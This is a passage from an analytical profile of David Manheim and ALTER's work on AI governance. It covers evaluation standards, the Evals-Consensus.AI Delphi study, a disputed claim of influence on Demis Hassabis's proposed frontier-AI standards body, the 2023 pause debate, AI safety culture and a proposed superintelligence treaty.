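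Manheim's work at ISO is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. In late 2024 ALTER conceded that the risk was plausibly outpacing work on the human oversight standard. It defends the work on the grounds that standards can acquire legal weight. This defence is reasonable for a guide to human oversight, because what an overseer needs changes little from one model to the next, but it would be a poor defence of a fixed list of tests.

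ISO's existing audit standard also leaves open much of the gap the board is supposed to fill. ISO 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for auditing a company's AI management system but does not cover individual AI systems, according to Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*.

### American, European and ISO work on evaluation

The board is still only an idea, but ALTER has worked on evaluation through existing bodies. In 2024 it joined the AI safety consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as ALTER reported that summer. It also recruited Asher Brass, of the research group IAPS, as a fellow working on NIST and cybersecurity, and co-hosted a private event on how organisations can contribute to safety standards.

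In the consortium, ALTER worked mainly on biological risks from AI models, and to a lesser extent on how companies should report on their systems. Manheim gave a presentation on how sophisticated actors might use AI to cause biological harm. ALTER hoped to inform companies and make testing and reporting normal practice, but did not expect NIST to impose standards. ALTER wrote that by mid-2025 the change of US president had slowed the consortium, and that the law mostly prevented members from sharing the work with outsiders. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what ALTER contributed. ALTER did not mention the consortium in its next two updates.

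Manheim took part as an individual expert in drafting the EU's code of practice, which sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. He argued that the safety process should give priority to external auditors and evaluations. ALTER praised the people who chaired the drafting, but it did not identify, then or in its later updates, any passage that Manheim had changed.

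The newest of these projects is in the SC 42 joint working group on evaluation, which James Gealy of the non-profit SaferAI helps lead. As of mid-2026, the work was still at an early stage.

### Evals-Consensus.AI

Manheim has spent much more time on Evals-Consensus.AI, a loose coalition of people and organisations trying to establish what specialists in AI evaluation agree on. ALTER says Manheim helps mainly with methods, connections and fundraising. Irving Torres leads the coalition, and Andrea Loehr leads its literature review.

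The project uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. They answer anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous expert. After each round, the organisers show everyone the group's answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise their own answers.

For example, 30 experts might consider whether evaluators should publish every question in a test. If 18 (60%) agree in the first round, the proposal falls short of a threshold of, say, 80%. Several experts object that publication would let developers train on the questions. The organisers reword the proposal so that evaluators may give the questions to an independent party instead, and 25 experts (83%) now agree, though the new proposal may be weaker than the original. The result also depends on whom the organisers invited, and the experts could be wrong even when they agree.

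ALTER reported that by mid-2026 the rounds were complete and the organisers were writing up the results. It did not say how many experts had taken part or what they had agreed on. ALTER expects the results to show policymakers and standards bodies where experts agree and disagree, but not to settle how to evaluate AI.

The literature review that feeds into the Delphi rounds is already public as part of *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026), a larger paper with more than 40 authors, including Manheim and Loehr. The reviewers screened 748 candidate papers, selected 52 that proposed ways to evaluate AI or report the results, and extracted 730 recommendations. They used these to develop a framework for what an evaluation report should contain, from the purpose of the test to how others can repeat it.

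The authors then built a platform that applies part of this framework to about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 tests. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had reported on the same test, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these details and the developers gave none. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the authors' 5% threshold about half the time.

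This is the best evidence so far for Manheim's complaint about self-reporting, because it means a regulator can rarely compare a developer's score with anyone else's. The exact percentages are uncertain because the platform collects much of its information automatically from public sources and may miss details published elsewhere. Scores can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as a different prompt. Even a complete card cannot show that the test was good.

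Evals-Consensus.AI shares this field with a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, which completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes can apply their guidance in their own tests, whereas Evals-Consensus.AI has to persuade others to use its results. If its results conflict with the institutes' guidance, the project will have added to the proliferation of standards that Manheim set out to reduce.

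### The claim of influence on Demis Hassabis

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called on the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to set up a standards body for frontier AI. ALTER cited this proposal as an example of its "likely impact", reporting that language models had estimated a 40% probability that its 2025 paper substantively informed the proposal, directly or indirectly.

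The two designs do have a good deal in common. Each involves a standing body that draws on independent experts, keeps its rules current and learns from financial regulation. Both also include a role for outside auditors and the hope of common international standards. But the bodies would do different jobs:

| | Manheim and colleagues | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Write and revise the rules for audits | Write tests and run them on models |
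| What it examines | Models, their development, and the company's governance and culture | Mainly the dangerous capabilities of models |
| Systems covered | General models and specific applications | Frontier models only |
| Financial model | FASB, which writes accounting rules | FINRA, which polices American brokers |
| Government's role | A partner, with the board independent of it | Federal oversight of the body |
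| Funding | Left open | Mostly from industry |
| Power over releases | Unclear | Voluntary review at first, later a required pass |

Hassabis proposes that companies submit models up to 30 days before release, with the tests updated perhaps every quarter. The body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. The essay has no equivalent of the paper's most distinctive idea, a rule that auditors must report failures even after a company has fixed them.

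Hassabis could also have found the idea in more obvious places. He spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios that the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed an agency modelled on the aviation regulator. People who want to regulate a new industry often borrow from the rules for an older one, so two groups can easily choose finance as a model independently.

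The 40% figure adds almost nothing to this comparison. Unless someone gave the language models private information, they had no information about what Hassabis had read or what the people in those meetings had said, so they could only guess by comparing the texts. ALTER did not say which models it used, what it asked them or how much their answers varied. A question that names only one possible source may also lead a model to overrate that source.

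Suppose that, before comparing the texts, one gave the paper a 2% chance of having informed the proposal. To raise that to 40%, the similarities would have to be about 33 times as likely if Hassabis had drawn on the paper as if he had not. Shared features as general as expert boards and regular updates are too weak as evidence for that. With a higher starting estimate, weaker evidence would be enough to reach 40%, but most of the 40% would then come from the starting estimate.

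ALTER could have checked the method by asking the same models about similar papers that Hassabis's team could not have seen. If those also scored around 40%, the score would not be evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a citation, a draft sent to DeepMind, or a statement from someone who worked on the proposal. Hassabis cites no papers, so the lack of a citation to this one is only weak evidence against influence. ALTER has not reported asking anyone at DeepMind.

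## Manheim's views on regulating frontier AI

Companies can ignore most of the standards and audit rules that ALTER works on, but Manheim also wants binding law for the most capable models. In 2023 he called for a ban on large new models that no international regulator had reviewed. In March 2026 he called for a treaty that would ban building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it is known to be safe.

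### The 2023 proposal for a moratorium

In March 2023, about 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems. That September, the EA Forum held a debate on whether to campaign for a pause. Manheim wrote two posts for it, "What's in a Pause?" and "How could a moratorium fail?", dated 16 and 22 September in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*.

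Manheim called on every country to immediately pass a law against training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, without review by an international body with the power to block it. The ban would begin in 2025 and last until countries had agreed on international rules requiring review of potentially dangerous models.

In practice this is a licensing system. Developers could go ahead if their model passed the review, and the regulator could stop a model before anything went wrong. Scott Alexander, in his summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), compared the regulator to the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator would fast-track small models and trivial new uses of existing ones, and watch new frontier models closely. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and Manheim's plan would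 put a similar burden on AI developers.

Alexander also described a pause that the leading laboratory could carry out alone, using its lead over its rivals to work on safety. Manheim's version requires governments because it binds the rivals too.

As a stopgap, Manheim suggested making developers jointly liable with users and with firms that build products on their models for misuse, copyright violation and illegal discrimination. A victim could then claim the full damages from any one of them. Developers would have a good reason to help write clear rules, since they might have to pay for a customer's misconduct. He also wanted governments to track computing power. He expected domestic politics to produce rules on taxes and intellectual property anyway, but thought these would do nothing about the largest risks. The international ban was partly meant to keep those risks on the agenda.

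No country passed such a law. It would have been hard to write, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and developers have since matched that model with much smaller ones. One reader raised a similar problem at the time, arguing that progress in software mattered more than growth in computing power. Manheim answered that such points belonged in a technical discussion of the rules, and that it made little sense to focus on them when the question was whether to have a moratorium at all. But these points do bear on whether to have a moratorium, because one that stops the wrong models is much less useful.

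### Objections to the moratorium

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a temporary halt makes a sudden jump in AI abilities more likely. Chips would keep improving during the halt, so when it ended companies could train much larger models straight away instead of working up to them. Belrose also expected research to move to countries outside the agreement.

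Manheim agreed that a jump would be more likely if countries stopped and then removed every limit, but said nobody was proposing that. On the second point, he replied that Belrose had simply assumed that international arms control for AI was impossible. His own plan sets no end date for the limits. Still, a later government could repeal the law overnight, which would produce the result Belrose described even though nobody had planned it.

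Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but governments turn some moratoriums into indefinite bans, and Barnett thought proposing an indefinite pause on AI would probably do net harm. Manheim's plan is open to this objection because it sets no end date, and because a regulator would get the blame for approving a dangerous model but little credit for approving a useful one. In the comments on his first post, Manheim allowed that the regime might be permanent.

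He wrote this in answer to a reader who had asked how anyone could enforce a moratorium on Iran, North Korea and Russia. Manheim replied that none of them made the necessary chips or was close to the frontier, so monitoring built into chips, together with restrictions on cloud computing, would give them little chance of catching up. He pointed out that export controls had helped to delay nuclear programmes for decades. He thought that if countries outside that group agreed to a moratorium, the problem could wait until at least the 2030s. His answer leaves out China, which makes chips and has leading developers of its own, so a moratorium without it would hold back only one side of the competition.

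Another reader objected that Manheim was using harms from specialised systems to justify a pause on frontier ones. One of Manheim's examples was MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that researchers had repurposed to design toxic molecules. A halt to frontier language models would not have affected it. Manheim replied that governments needed to track computing power in both cases. This is a weak answer, because the researchers ran MegaSyn on their own server, and tracking large clusters of chips would not have detected it.

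Some participants were closer to Manheim's position or wanted to go further. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that the world needed a pause on large training runs and that countries should arrange it through a multilateral agreement. Greg Colbourn called in October for a global stop to frontier development until there was a consensus that it was safe. A commenter on Manheim's post argued that thoroughly enforcing existing copyright and privacy law would be enough to stop companies from building frontier models. Manheim supported action against uses that were already illegal, but did not expect it to deal with the most extreme risks.

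Manheim's plan was milder than a global stop. It would have left existing models alone and given companies more than a year to train larger ones before the ban began. When Belrose took him to favour waiting, Manheim answered that he wanted to stop larger and more dangerous models immediately, as a prelude to a global moratorium. His proposal only partly matched this, because countries would have passed the law immediately but the ban would have applied only from 2025.

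### Safety culture at AI companies

A regulator can judge a model only by the information it receives, so a licensing law also depends on the honesty of the company's staff. Manheim had addressed this problem earlier in 2023 in a preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, which he summarised in *Safety culture for AI is important but isn't going to be easy*. He argued that audits and standards can help people who care about safety, but that where people do not care, most safety measures turn into box-ticking and companies avoid regulation or make it useless. His example was the carmakers that cheated on emissions tests.

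In aviation, safety culture is largely about who may speak up. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off while another airliner was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the runway was clear, and the captain insisted that it was. The planes collided, killing 583 people. Airlines have since trained crews to challenge a captain. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons for AI from past disasters, similarly describes culture as a frame that lets a junior pilot override a senior one when necessary for safety.

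Manheim's preprint used the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as its prototypical case for nuclear power. Investigators found that the plant's culture, along with technical and operational failures, had allowed the accident. Public pressure then led to major reforms.

AI companies lack several things that helped these industries. Pilots share the danger of a crash because they are aboard the aircraft, whereas most risks from AI are rare, lie in the future or fall on people outside the company. Airlines can drill their crews with checklists for known problems such as engine failure, but nobody has a checklist for accidents of a kind that has never happened. People in the field also disagree about what the risks are. Manheim also blamed habits that AI companies had inherited from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from startups that want to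 "move fast and break things". Because companies were not hiring people who cared about safety culture, a manager who wanted to change this would have had few allies.

Manheim wanted AI companies to develop their own routines, such as methods for identifying future risks, test attacks on their own models, and audits. He thought audits would be most useful once a company prioritized safety, but that until then they could at least make it widely known that it did not.

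This limits what the law can do. A government can order an audit and publish the results, but it cannot make an engineer mention a doubt. But it can make safety failures expensive, as they already are for airlines and nuclear plants. The regulator he proposed that September, which would have the power to reject a model, would put AI companies in much the same position.

A reader of *Safety culture for AI is important but isn't going to be easy* on LessWrong, another discussion site, doubted the nuclear precedent. Chernobyl and Fukushima both came after Three Mile Island and were far worse. The reader took this as a sign that the industry had settled for minimum criteria instead of a real safety culture. The reply linked to an article on the rise and fall of nuclear safety culture. But the two later accidents happened in the Soviet Union and Japan, so they are poor evidence about the American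 reforms. They show that one country's safety culture does not protect it from accidents at another country's reactors, which is an argument for international rules.

Manheim's later plan for an audit standards board would have auditors examine a company's safety culture too. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives a reason for caution, because culture is not a component a company can install. It affects which actions staff regard as legitimate, but does not carry them out. An auditor could look for signs of a good culture, such as launches that junior staff had delayed, but a company that knew what the auditor was looking for could arrange a few.

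### Lighter rules for less capable models

Manheim does not want strict rules for all AI. In January 2025, while he was taking part in drafting the EU's code of practice, ALTER regretted the "unfortunate level of focus" on risks that it believed did not pass a cost-benefit assessment for regulation, especially for non-frontier models. It did not say which risks it meant.

An example illustrates the likely reasoning. Suppose a risk assessment costs €200,000. This adds 0.1% to the cost of a model that took €200 million to train, but 50% to the cost of one that took €400,000, and the harm the assessment might prevent is probably much smaller for the second model. The fast track for small models in the 2023 debate rests on the same idea.

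A threshold based on size, like the one Manheim proposed in 2023, would miss dangerous models that are not frontier models. For example, a specialised biological model might help someone design a pathogen, a risk ALTER itself works on, yet be useless for almost everything else. In its complaint about the EU code, ALTER does not say how it would regulate such a model.

### A treaty on superintelligence

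Manheim seems to have published little about pauses or bans for some time after the 2023 debate. None of his LessWrong posts between May 2024 and October 2025 mentions a pause, a ban or licensing in its title. He returned to the subject on 26 March 2026 in *"What exactly would an international AI treaty say?" is a bad objection*.

The objection in the title is that nobody can yet describe the technical terms of a global AI treaty. Manheim accepts this but does not think it prevents negotiations. He argues that countries can work out the details as they negotiate if they largely share a clear goal. In his view, the important questions are whether a joint global risk requires action and whether countries could verify and enforce an agreement, and he says experts answer yes to both.

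His example of failure is the pandemic treaty, proposed in 2021 before countries had agreed what it was for. In his view it ended up as a "mishmash" with no real commitments. Nuclear weapons are his example of success. Governments agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and over several decades they negotiated separate treaties on testing, proliferation and missiles. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an attempt to solve the whole problem at once, and would have put all nuclear weapons under international control. It failed even though the Soviet Union's counterproposal had the same goal.

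Manheim wants an international treaty to ensure that "no-one builds ASI" (artificial superintelligence) "until we are sure it is safe". A company that found a way around the rules would have to stop, and the rules would change. He leaves open which chips to track, how to measure dangerous capabilities and whether to ban existing frontier systems. He also supports narrower rules, such as bans on autonomous weapons and nonconsensual pornography, as long as they do not delay the main treaty. He wants talks to begin now because international coordination is slow.

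A reader pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, had already published a draft treaty. Manheim replied that such proposals "won't go anywhere" and would not determine the terms of a real treaty. Another reader agreed with him and compared treaty negotiations to trade talks, where neither side knows at the start what the other will concede. On this view, it is far too early to say that China or the United States would never sign.

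Manheim is right that negotiators rarely begin with a finished text, but his nuclear comparison is weaker than he suggests. He writes that nuclear powers have generally embraced a policy of no first use, yet the United States, Russia, Britain and France all reserve the right to strike first with nuclear weapons. The treaties also left thousands of warheads in place, and the non-proliferation treaty lets five countries keep theirs. By Manheim's own account, a treaty on superintelligence would have to stop every builder. Its aim is therefore closer to that of the failed Baruch Plan than to those of the nuclear treaties that succeeded. His best answer is probably still his 2023 point that few countries can make the chips.

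The 2026 post is less specific than the 2023 proposal. It has no size limit or starting date, and it is about superintelligence, whereas the earlier ban would have covered anything larger than GPT-4. In both, developers must not proceed until someone has established that doing so is safe, and the decision has to be international. Manheim may still want individual countries to license frontier models while they negotiate, but no statement by him on national licensing since 2023 was found.
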